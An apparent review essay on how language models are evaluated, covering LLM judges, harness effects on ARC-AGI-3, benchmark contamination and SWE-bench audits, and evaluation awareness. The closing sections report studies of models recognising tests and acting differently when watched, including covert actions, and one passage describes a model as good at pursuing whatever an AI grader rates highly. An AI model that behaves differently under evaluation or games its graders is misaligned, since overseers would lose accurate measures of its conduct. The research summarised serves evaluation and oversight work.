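In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues propose an alternative to multiple choice. The model answers each question without seeing the options, and a second model judges whether the reply matches the reference answer. They tested this method by having people grade answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Recent models used as graders, even small ones, agreed with the human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other, while multiple-choice marks agreed poorly with the human grades. Switching to answer matching also changed the ranking of several models.

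Answer matching therefore seems the better choice for questions with one short, definite answer. It doesn't work for questions such as "Which of these statements is true?", which make no sense without the options. It would also repeat any errors in the answer key.

### Another model as judge

Many tasks, such as writing a letter of complaint, have no single correct answer, so researchers often ask a language model to judge the answers, either by scoring each one or by choosing the better of two. Chandak and colleagues found that models judging without a reference answer agreed poorly with people, even on questions that had a correct answer.

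Anand measured how far such judgements can distinguish one system from another. Nine judges scored the 42 systems' answers from 0 to 5, three times each, and the whole study produced 350,000 judgements. Some of the variation in scores reflects differences between systems on which the judges agree. Call its variance σₛ². Some reflects the tastes of individual judges, when one favours system A and another favours system B. Call that σₛⱼ². As the number of questions grows, the reliability of a comparison by n judges approaches

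σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₛⱼ²/n).

The formula no longer contains the number of questions. A judge's preference for a system's style recurs across questions, so adding more questions does not average it out. If σₛ² is 0.06 and σₛⱼ² is 0.04, reliability with one judge cannot exceed 0.60, however many questions the researcher adds. The limit rises to 0.75 with two judges and 0.82 with three.

For MT-Bench, a widely used set of open-ended questions, Anand found a limit of 0.60 for one judge. But the nine judges included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one. With only the six current judges, the limit rose to just under 0.80, the usual minimum, and on three other question sets it was between 0.83 and 0.93. The number of judges needed to reach 0.80 also fell from 18 to 3 when Anand replaced a generic rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, ten-point scale and reference answers.

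Asking which of two answers is better raised the limit for one judge to 0.986. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons of this kind was about 7 points, so a researcher who always put the new system first could find a typical improvement even if the two systems were equally good. Showing each pair in both orders reveals the bias and lets the researcher average it out.

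Two technical faults also affected Anand's measurements. The service that passed requests to the judges had stored their earlier replies, and at first it returned exact copies in 99.8% of repeat runs, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent. Some judges returned empty replies because the output limit left room for a score but not for the reasoning before it.

Adding judges does not correct a bias they all share. If every judge scores long answers higher, wordy systems benefit across the board, and Anand's formula counts the gain as a real difference between systems. Comparison with human marks can reveal such a bias, but high agreement does not rule it out, as Arawjo (2026) shows in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. Suppose people rate models A and B equally, and a judge gives the same marks as they do, plus 0.2 points for A's longer answers.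 The judge's marks will correlate almost perfectly with the human ones, yet with thousands of answers, a standard significance test will probably show a significant advantage for A. For many measures of agreement, the risk of such false findings in Arawjo's simulations was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

The remedy is to have people mark a random sample of the answers and measure the judge's error. The simplest correction takes the human mark minus the judge's mark for each answer in the sample, averages these differences, and adds the result to the judge's average over all answers. If the judge gives A an average of 3.7 and its marks in the sample are 0.2 too high on average, the corrected average is 3.5. The margin of error has to include uncertainty from the small human sample, and Arawjo's software gives no result with fewer than 15 human marks.

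A check on one model's answers may not hold for the next model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is a user's impression, not a measurement. If it is right, human graders should mark a fresh sample of each new model's answers.

### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

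ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. Players aren't told the rules or the goal and have to discover both by playing. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people who are new to the game. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in one set-up and 70.3% in another. Since the games record progress directly, neither rigid answer matching nor a biased judge can explain the gap.

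The two set-ups use different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each state of the game, passes on its actions and controls what it can remember in between. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the record of moves and some brief notes. It also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had older material summarised instead of deleted, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as many tokens.

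This also makes earlier failures harder to explain. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the most common failure was that a model noticed what an action did, such as rotating an object, but formed a false idea of how the game worked. That description may be accurate, but the harness may have caused some of these failures, because a model that loses its reasoning after every move will find it hard to correct a mistaken theory.

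ARC Prize now uses two harnesses and labels their results separately. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, where a model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed. The figures below come from Faisal and from ARC Prize's list of results.

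| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 scores highest with the Standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra scores highest with the adapter. With the adapter, all three models are so close to the maximum that the games hardly distinguish them. ARC Prize also bases its scores on a single run, so a two-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

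ARC Prize published results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra at six reasoning levels. Its Standard scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, while its adapter scores ranged from 96.7%, with reasoning switched off, to 99.9%. On these games, what the model could remember mattered much more than how long it could reason before a move.

The Next Web's title *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same two memory features, the model scored only 38.3% on the public games. Those games are somewhat harder than the ones used for the official scores, but that is unlikely to explain the gap of about 60 points between this score and GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%. Astra needed both its own abilities and the right harness to score that high.

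ARC Prize defended its uniform settings as the way to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. If every developer supplied its own software, a high score might reflect better engineering around an ordinary model. But the same harness can suit one model better than another, and OpenAI had trained its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning. The adapter seems fairer in one respect for comparisons with people, because human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago. ARC Prize used the adapter when it found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

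Results become hard to compare when there is no limit on the software added to a model. In Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happens in the game and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 made the first attempt. If it scored below 80 on a game, Claude Fable 5 played that game again and the higher score counted. The result of about 99% therefore measures two models using this software, with a second attempt at low-scoring games, rather than either model alone.

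### Choosing and reporting a procedure

Ranking models or tracking progress over time calls for a standard procedure, so that differences in scores cannot come from differences in how the models were tested. To find out what people can do with a model, testers should use the procedure that works best for it. A company choosing a product should test it with the features its staff will use. Someone assessing whether a model could carry out a cyberattack should look for the most effective set-up, since an attacker will do the same. Even then, a failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the procedures tried so far. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 13.3% was measured correctly, but it was a poor guide to what the model could do.

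Researchers who search for the best procedure should spend similar effort on each model and search on questions that are not in the final test. Suppose twenty prompts each have a true accuracy of 70%, and a researcher tries each on a different random sample of 200 questions. The best of the twenty will score about 76% by luck. Testing that prompt on new questions would give an estimate of about 70%.

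Published studies often leave out what readers need to repeat them. Baltes and colleagues describe a review of 85 software engineering papers about language models. Eighteen used OpenAI models and supplied code or data. Five of those were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. Unannounced changes to the models may be one reason the results differed. In Anand's audit of 628 papers, fewer than a quarter stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once.

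A usable report gives the model version and test dates, the full prompts with any system prompt and worked examples, and all settings and limits. It also describes the harness and tools, the number of attempts and how they were combined, and the marking rule or the judge's version and instructions. ARC Prize publishes its configuration files and recordings of the games, and leaves tools off except where noted in a file. It also keeps web search off because searches could leak its unpublished games. Baltes and colleagues recommend including the session logs as well. With the original replies, other researchers can correct a marking error or try a different judge even after the provider has withdrawn the model.

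## When the model has already seen the questions

Contamination can inflate a score even when the questions are sound and the procedure is fair. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems in a set without having seen them before. Its training data included 30% of the set with answers, and it gets 95% of those problems right. Its score is 0.70 × 60% + 0.30 × 95% = 70.5%, about ten points too high. A researcher who knew which problems were in the training data could drop them and report 60%.

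A model that has memorised the questions can outscore a more capable one. In *CoEval* (2026), researchers trained a model with half a billion parameters until it had memorised 200 public science questions. It scored 100% on them, while the far more capable GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions of the same kind, it scored 74% and GPT-4o mini scored 81%.

However, the calculation assumes that a model has either seen a problem or not, and that seeing one problem doesn't improve its accuracy on the others. Both assumptions often fail, because exposure takes several forms. The table illustrates these forms with the problem about Janet's ducks.

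| Kind of exposure | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | A web page in the training data gives the problem and the answer, 18 | Search the training data for the same words |
| Paraphrase or translation | The same problem in French, or with hens instead of ducks | Compare meanings, since few of the words match |
| Same method | A baker makes 20 rolls, keeps two, gives away five and sells the rest for $3 each | Judge whether learning to solve one problem is enough to solve the other |
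| Training for the format | Thousands of short word problems whose solutions end with a number in a box | Ask what the developer trained on, or give every model the same practice |
| Answer found during the test | The model searches the web and opens the copy on Hugging Face | Read the record of its searches |

### Equivalent problems in the training data

Developers usually look for contamination by matching words. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a filter that looks for sequences of eight tokens that also occur in test items and removes the documents that match closely enough. The filter found little contamination, but it misses paraphrases and translations, as the report acknowledges. More thorough checks are possible on a small scale. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items,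 about five million pairs, and looks for similar meanings as well as similar words. The same check would take far more computation on the main training data of a large model, which runs to trillions of tokens.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much the usual filters miss. They studied Olmo 3, a model whose developer publishes its training data. They searched about 260 gigabytes of text, made up of all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the much larger first-stage data. A program turned each passage and test item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then found the passages closest to each item. A language model then judged whether each of these passages was a "semantic duplicate", meaning that learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item.

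They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. They also reproduced the filters that several developers have published. The best filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. Filtering had also missed exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's training data. Olmo 3's developers had reported a score on ZebraLogic and have since corrected the error.

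The MBPP result is less alarming because one of the exercises asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which programmers have written and published many times. The CodeForces figure is less certain because it counts a problem if the judge labels even one of the 100 closest passages in any of five datasets a duplicate. In a check against human labels, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. At that rate, 100 passages with no duplicates would almost always produce at least one false match. Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the matches, which should have removed many of these errors. They regard 76% as a lower bound because they searched only a small part of the first-stage data and the judge also missed some real duplicates.

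Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, so they rely on indirect signs, such as a model's agreement with mistakes in the answer key. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, had models answer 100 questions using several versions of each, with parts deleted and rewritten. Several models did better than with the full questions, which the paper attributes to memories of the test. But differences of a few points between two runs of 100 questions can easily be due to chance, and several incomplete versions may together help even a model that has never seen the test.

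### Training on half of a question set

Spiesberger and colleagues then measured how duplicates affect scores. They split three question sets in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on one half. The training data contained either exact copies or rewritten versions of the problems, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They tested the model on both halves and on a related control set. The table gives its accuracy in per cent, with a range where they tried several kinds of rewriting.

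| Question set | Training | Half used for training | Other half | Control set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Rewritten versions | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| MBPP (Python exercises) | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Rewritten versions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
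| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Rewritten versions | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |

On the murder mysteries, exact copies raised accuracy by about 21 points on both the seen and unseen halves. A researcher who checked for contamination by comparing the two halves would find a difference of 0.6 points and conclude that contamination hardly mattered. Similarly, in the example at the start of this section, if exposure also lifts the model's accuracy on the unseen problems from 60% to 70%, its overall score becomes 77.5%. Dropping the problems it saw lowers the score only to 70%, which is still ten points above the 60% it would have scored without exposure.

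The effect varies between question sets. Training on exact copies of MBPP problems helped mainly with those problems. Training on rewritten ZebraLogic problems barely helped, and one kind of rewriting lowered accuracy by more than eight points. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of that set.

Spiesberger and colleagues also mixed the duplicates into ordinary training data. Of the 10,000 examples, 500 were rewritten murder mysteries, four for each of the 125 in one half of the set. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than the same models trained without the mysteries. Four duplicates per question in 10,000 examples is the rate the researchers estimated for MBPP. They found no natural duplicates of the murder mysteries in the data they searched, so the experiment shows a possible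 effect of that rate but doesn't establish that duplicates raised Olmo 3's published score. Olmo 3 also showed no gain on the other half after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse.

Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow generalization" if it extends to the rest of a question set but not to related sets. Their evidence that the gains don't extend to related sets is weak. Olmo 3 scores 28% on the control for the murder mysteries, where guessing would give about 24%, so the control may be too hard to register an improvement. The control for the logic puzzles comes from a different field, science. The best-matched control is HumanEval, another set of short programming tasks, where the rewritten MBPP exercises raised accuracy by almost 12 points. The experiments show that duplicates can inflate a score well beyond the duplicated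 items, but they don't show that the model learned nothing of wider use. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and advise evaluators to report a control from the same field on which the model scores well above chance.

### New questions and equal practice

Two studies from 2024 looked for signs that models had already seen the questions, without searching training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on GSM8K with their scores on GSM1k, a new set of 1,205 problems with matching numbers of steps and sizes of answers. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k identified the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Some models lost up to 8% in accuracy on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy at almost every size.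 The leading models did about equally well on both sets.

Memorised text explained only part of the losses. Models that gave the GSM8K text a higher probability tended to lose more, but the rank correlation was just 0.36. One of the models with the largest losses gave the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models lost little, although their published training data include a few GSM8K problems. Even models with large losses had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

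The experiments on split question sets make the leading models' results less reassuring. GSM1k resembles GSM8K so closely that practice on one could raise scores on both. Comparing scores on the two sets can therefore show whether a model has memorized particular problems, but not whether practice has raised its scores on all problems of that type. GSM1k scores are still good evidence for the narrower claim that a model can solve grade-school word problems it has never seen.

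Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied the broader gain by comparing 56 models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report adding questions and instructions to the main training data. Among models trained with the same amount of computing, the newer ones scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then trained all the models on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more, and the remaining differences were small and not statistically significant.

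Practice with the format seems to explain this better than memorised questions do. The newer models had no apparent advantage on two other question sets, ARC and HellaSwag, in the usual test, which does not ask the model to answer with the letter of an option. An advantage appeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues turned the same questions into MMLU-style multiple choice.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" to mean preparing a model for the kind of task a test contains. They do not consider it malpractice, since a developer has good reason to train a model for the work people will give it. But it distorts comparisons, because one model may score higher only through more practice. They propose giving every model the same practice before the test, and Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt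 (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, recommend making this a standard part of testing. It requires extra computing, suitable practice material and permission to fine-tune every model. The resulting score also describes the model after practice, which may differ from the version people use.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In tests of programming, contamination and faulty marking can reinforce each other. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 public Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the repair. It passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests, most of which the project's programmers wrote. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February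 2026) advised developers to stop reporting scores on it.

OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and a further team rechecked any fault they reported. They found material faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests insist on details that the description doesn't mention. One set of tests loads a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.
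- In 18.8%, the tests check for something the description leaves out. One description covers a single error in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three.
- The other 5.1% have various other faults.

OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed. Faulty tests cause failures, so the figure of 59.4% does not describe the whole set. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the 500, but the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover the whole set. Choosing problems that a model often fails also tends to miss tests that are too lenient, since those let wrong solutions pass.

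The second part of the audit tested whether models had memorized the solutions. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem over 15 turns, varying its approach. Because GPT-5 had the solutions, a judge model checked in the strongest cases that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 produced an exact repair from a fragment of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change and quoted the programmer's comment above it word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details from only a problem's identification number. OpenAI published examples but no count of the problems each model remembered, so the audit proves the models were exposed to some of the material but doesn't show how much this raised their scores.

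Faulty tests make such memorization more useful. In the `get_annotation` problem, a model that writes its own fix will probably choose a different name and fail, while one that has memorized the project's later code can pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required an `edit_only` option that was not in the problem description. The model's reasoning included the detail that the project had added this option around version 4.1.

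Suppose two models can each solve 80% of sound problems, but 16 of every 100 problems require a name that the description doesn't give. The first model remembers none of these names and scores 67.2%. The second remembers half of them, so it also solves 80% of those eight problems and scores 73.6%, although it is no better at programming.

Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured the effect of such names in SWE-Milestone, another set of programming tasks. In 25 of 98 tasks, a test depended on a name or file location that a model could not infer. Parts of the code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Removing the affected tests changed some scores but left the ranking of the models largely unchanged.

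### The replacement

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. A day later, a programmer published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks carried out with Claude's help. The most common fault was overly lenient tests, and for one task, only an incorrect solution could pass the tests.

In July, OpenAI reached a similar view in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and retracted its recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Of those flagged, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken (27.4% of the public set), and software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, these figures are shares of the full public set, but they omit any broken tasks the filter missed.

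Models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers listed lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, which leaves about 25% with a different main fault, such as tests that reject correct solutions. If those tasks were impossible, no model could score much above 75%, so either some of the faults were less serious than the engineers thought, or models passed by guessing or remembering what the tests required.

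Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June because some models had copied solutions from the record of changes to a project's code, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned signs of memorisation in footnotes to their SWE-Bench Pro scores but continued to report the scores. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with audit results, leak checks and a second score on any cleaner part of the set. OpenAI did not say which SWE-Bench Pro tasks it considers broken, so other researchers can't recalculate scores without them.

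### Answers found during the test

Cleaning the training data does not help if a model can look up the answers. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used six sets of medical questions to test systems that search the web. They distinguished search results that only point to a question set, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that contain both question and answer. On one older set, Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research found pages with the answers for almost a quarter of the questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from another set.

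Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%. The effect can be small even when leaks are common, because a model may be able to answer the questions anyway. On the set where Google's system found many leaks, Tongyi scored 89% without web search and 91% with it. Search can also raise scores for reasons other than leaks. On 149 medical questions from HLE, web search raised Tongyi's score from 15% to 25%, but the search found a page with the answer for only three questions. Most of the gain probably came from ordinary research or less direct clues.

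### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Public copies of the questions and answers | Practice on similar public questions | Outsiders cannot check the answer key |
| Dated questions | Training on questions that appeared after training ended | Older questions that need the same method | Someone has to supply new questions continually |
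| Generated variants | Recall of one particular answer | Practice on the underlying pattern | Someone has to check new questions and answers |
| Canary strings | Accidental training on marked files | Paraphrases and copies without the mark | Little, but every developer has to cooperate |
| Testing in a closed environment | Developers' access to the questions | Practice on similar public questions | Secure facilities and staff |

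Keeping questions private helps keep them out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them for faults. Outsiders found the faults in SWE-Bench Pro because they could read its public tasks. As a compromise, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) releases 24 of its 100 programming tasks and withholds the rest. Researchers also have to send private questions to a commercial model's provider whenever they test the model. GSM1k's makers thought providers were unlikely to train on the questions but kept a few in reserve in case they did. They also promised to publish the set by June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95% on it.

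LiveCodeBench, which Ganhotra describes, records the date of each programming problem, so evaluators can test a model on only those that appeared after its training ended. They need to know when training ended, and scores may change over time because the new problems are easier or harder. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measures how well models predict newly published text, so it doesn't require anyone to write questions. New text is plentiful, but predicting it well is only indirect evidence that a model can do a particular task.

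The GSM1k paper points out that variants a program generates from a template cover only a tiny part of the possible problems. A model that has practised the ducks problem can still solve every version of it. Altered problems also have a separate use, which is to test how a model reasons.

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that the makers of a question set put in its files. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. OpenAI recommends strictly filtering for these strings and password-protecting published questions. Neither measure will stop someone from discussing a question online without including the string.

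NIST launched its closed testing programme in July 2026 with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST hopes to expand to hundreds of tasks. For now, it warns in its *FAQs* that people should not expect similar results on new data and tasks.

### When earlier learning is legitimate

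MMLU is meant to measure what a model learned in training. A correct answer to a virology question should count if the model learned the fact from a textbook, but not if it learned only which letter follows that question. In the second case, the model could fail if someone asked for the same fact in other words.

Whether training on similar questions invalidates a conclusion depends on the tasks the conclusion is about. If a company wants help with routine Python functions, it doesn't matter much that the training data contained equivalents of every MBPP exercise, because the data probably also contained equivalents of most of the company's requests. But the same MBPP score would be poor evidence that the model can invent a method for an unfamiliar problem.

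Spiesberger and colleagues consider the objection that developers could train models on all common tasks, making shallow generalization enough in practice. They accept that such training may make models useful, but reply that evaluators should then stop treating the test questions as new to the model. They also doubt that covering known tasks, however thoroughly, is the same as handling unfamiliar ones.

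The distinction matters most for tests like SWE-bench Verified. Programmers work better when they know a project's conventions and past releases, and the same knowledge is a legitimate advantage for a model. But every repair in the set was already public when recent models were trained, so a model may remember the solution, which it can't do when a company asks it to repair an error that nobody has fixed yet.

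## When the model recognises that it is being tested

A model can recognise a test even if it has never seen any of the questions. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, whether or not it changes the model's behaviour. If it does, the score may be a poor guide to how the model acts in ordinary use.

Workers may try harder while a researcher is watching, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* applies the term to models that change their behaviour when they detect a test. But a human participant has usually agreed to take part and may care what the researcher thinks. A model has to infer from the text whether it is being tested, and it may answer differently simply because its training rewarded certain answers to test-like questions. Companies monitor ordinary use as well as tests, so being watched doesn't distinguish the two.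 One advantage of studying models is that researchers can give fresh copies the same request with and without signs of a test.

### Recognition and bias

A person could probably tell the problem about Janet's ducks from a message that a real egg seller would type. A model may not register the difference, either internally or in words, and even if it does, its answer may not change. If a model recognises the problem as a GSM8K item every time but still answers 18, as it would for the egg seller, recognition has not biased its score.

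Suppose a model treats a share r of test prompts and a share q of comparable real prompts as tests, and is d percentage points more likely to refuse a harmful request when it does so. The test then overstates the refusal rate in ordinary use by (r − q) × d percentage points. If r is 0.9, q is 0.1 and d is 20, the overstatement is 16 points. If d is zero, there is no bias, however well the model spots tests. Most studies of evaluation awareness measure how well models separate the two kinds of prompt, which does not show how large d is.

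### How well models detect tests

Needham, Edkins and colleagues established the approach for these measurements in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best result was an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models carrying out tasks with tools.

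AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. If a model gives three test transcripts scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two real ones 0.5 and 0.2, the test transcript has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

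Accounts of how well people did in Needham's study differ. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives an upper bound of about 0.92, while *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a human baseline of 0.819. People clearly outperformed the best model by the first figure but only about matched it by the second.

Li and colleagues updated the method with 413 transcripts from tests, including tests that developers use to assess new models, and 333 from public records of real chats and coding sessions. Twelve models each answered up to five questions about each transcript, and a model's score for a transcript was the share of its answers that said "test". AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest model tested did best in each of the three commercial families, and stronger models have come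 out since.

A direct question about testing may make a model suspicious of everything, so Li and colleagues chose AUROC partly because it stays the same if every score rises equally. Their results still depend on how the questions are worded. When they asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind certain programming and office tasks, it almost never chose "test", but when they asked where the same transcripts came from, its average score was above 0.89. The models also agreed that real sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 looked more genuine than those written by other models, so an AUROC depends partly on which models wrote the transcripts. Li and colleagues regard their figures as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming it answers honestly, which they did not test.

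### Context or mere format

Exam questions often come with four lettered options, which real requests rarely have. A model could distinguish the two by layout alone, without recognising that it is being tested.

Nayan and colleagues examined whether 37 open models, with between half a billion and 32 billion parameters, recognise when they are being tested. On 500 chat transcripts, 24 of the models beat chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.714. Training to follow instructions added 0.05 to 0.17 within a family, while ten times as many parameters added only about 0.07. The researchers then used Devbunova's prompts, which present both test questions and real requests in exam and conversational formats. The best AUROC fell to 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, about chance. Much of these models' apparent awareness was therefore sensitivity to format.

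Devbunova found the same weakness in linear probes, simple formulas that classify a prompt from the numbers a model computes as it reads. A probe trained in the usual way, on exam questions and ordinary chats, labelled 94.5% of real requests as tests when they were put into exam format, and it missed every conversational test prompt. A probe trained on all four kinds of prompt mislabelled only 7.2% of the reformatted requests and caught all the conversational tests. This suggests that the model's internal numbers reflect more than format, but the second probe may instead have learned to recognise where the prompts came from. All the conversational tests came from one dataset, and a single language model had rewritten the real requests.

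Larger models may depend less on format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked small models to explain their verdicts. Layout and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons given by models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, but about 60% for models approaching 12 billion. These explanations may not describe how the models reached their verdicts.

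### What models say about being tested

Many reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can search it for remarks such as "this looks like a test". In Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau's *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes separated tests from real chats in all six open models, with AUROCs above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to an honesty test did not state any awareness of being tested. The prompts that the probe scored as most test-like were not reliably the ones that drew such remarks.

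Models can become better at recognising tests while mentioning them less often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the share of tests in which the model said unprompted that it was being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. The count also depends on how much of the reasoning researchers can see. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports clear signs of awareness in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning texts but in only 2.6% of the summaries. Counts of such remarks are therefore best read as a minimum estimate of how often models recognise tests.

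### Whether recognition changes the answers

Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) conclude that models' awareness of being tested has a limited effect on their behaviour. According to Donnelly and colleagues' summary of the study, adding remarks about being tested to open models' reasoning, or removing such remarks, changed the models' answers only slightly, if at all.

A model can notice that it is being tested and carry on as before. Its behaviour can also change during tests in a way that doesn't depend on whether its reasoning mentions testing. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used models trained to write a certain kind of code annotation more often in tests than in ordinary use. After they removed every detected remark about testing from the models' reasoning, a gap of 7.0% remained in one model and 65.3% in a second.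 The models were trained to have this habit, so these figures don't show how common such gaps are in normal models.

Donnelly and colleagues also cite an experiment by Schoen and colleagues (2025) whose results differ from Knecht's. In that experiment, inserting or removing similar reasoning did change how often models took covert actions. The results may differ because the two studies used different models and tasks.

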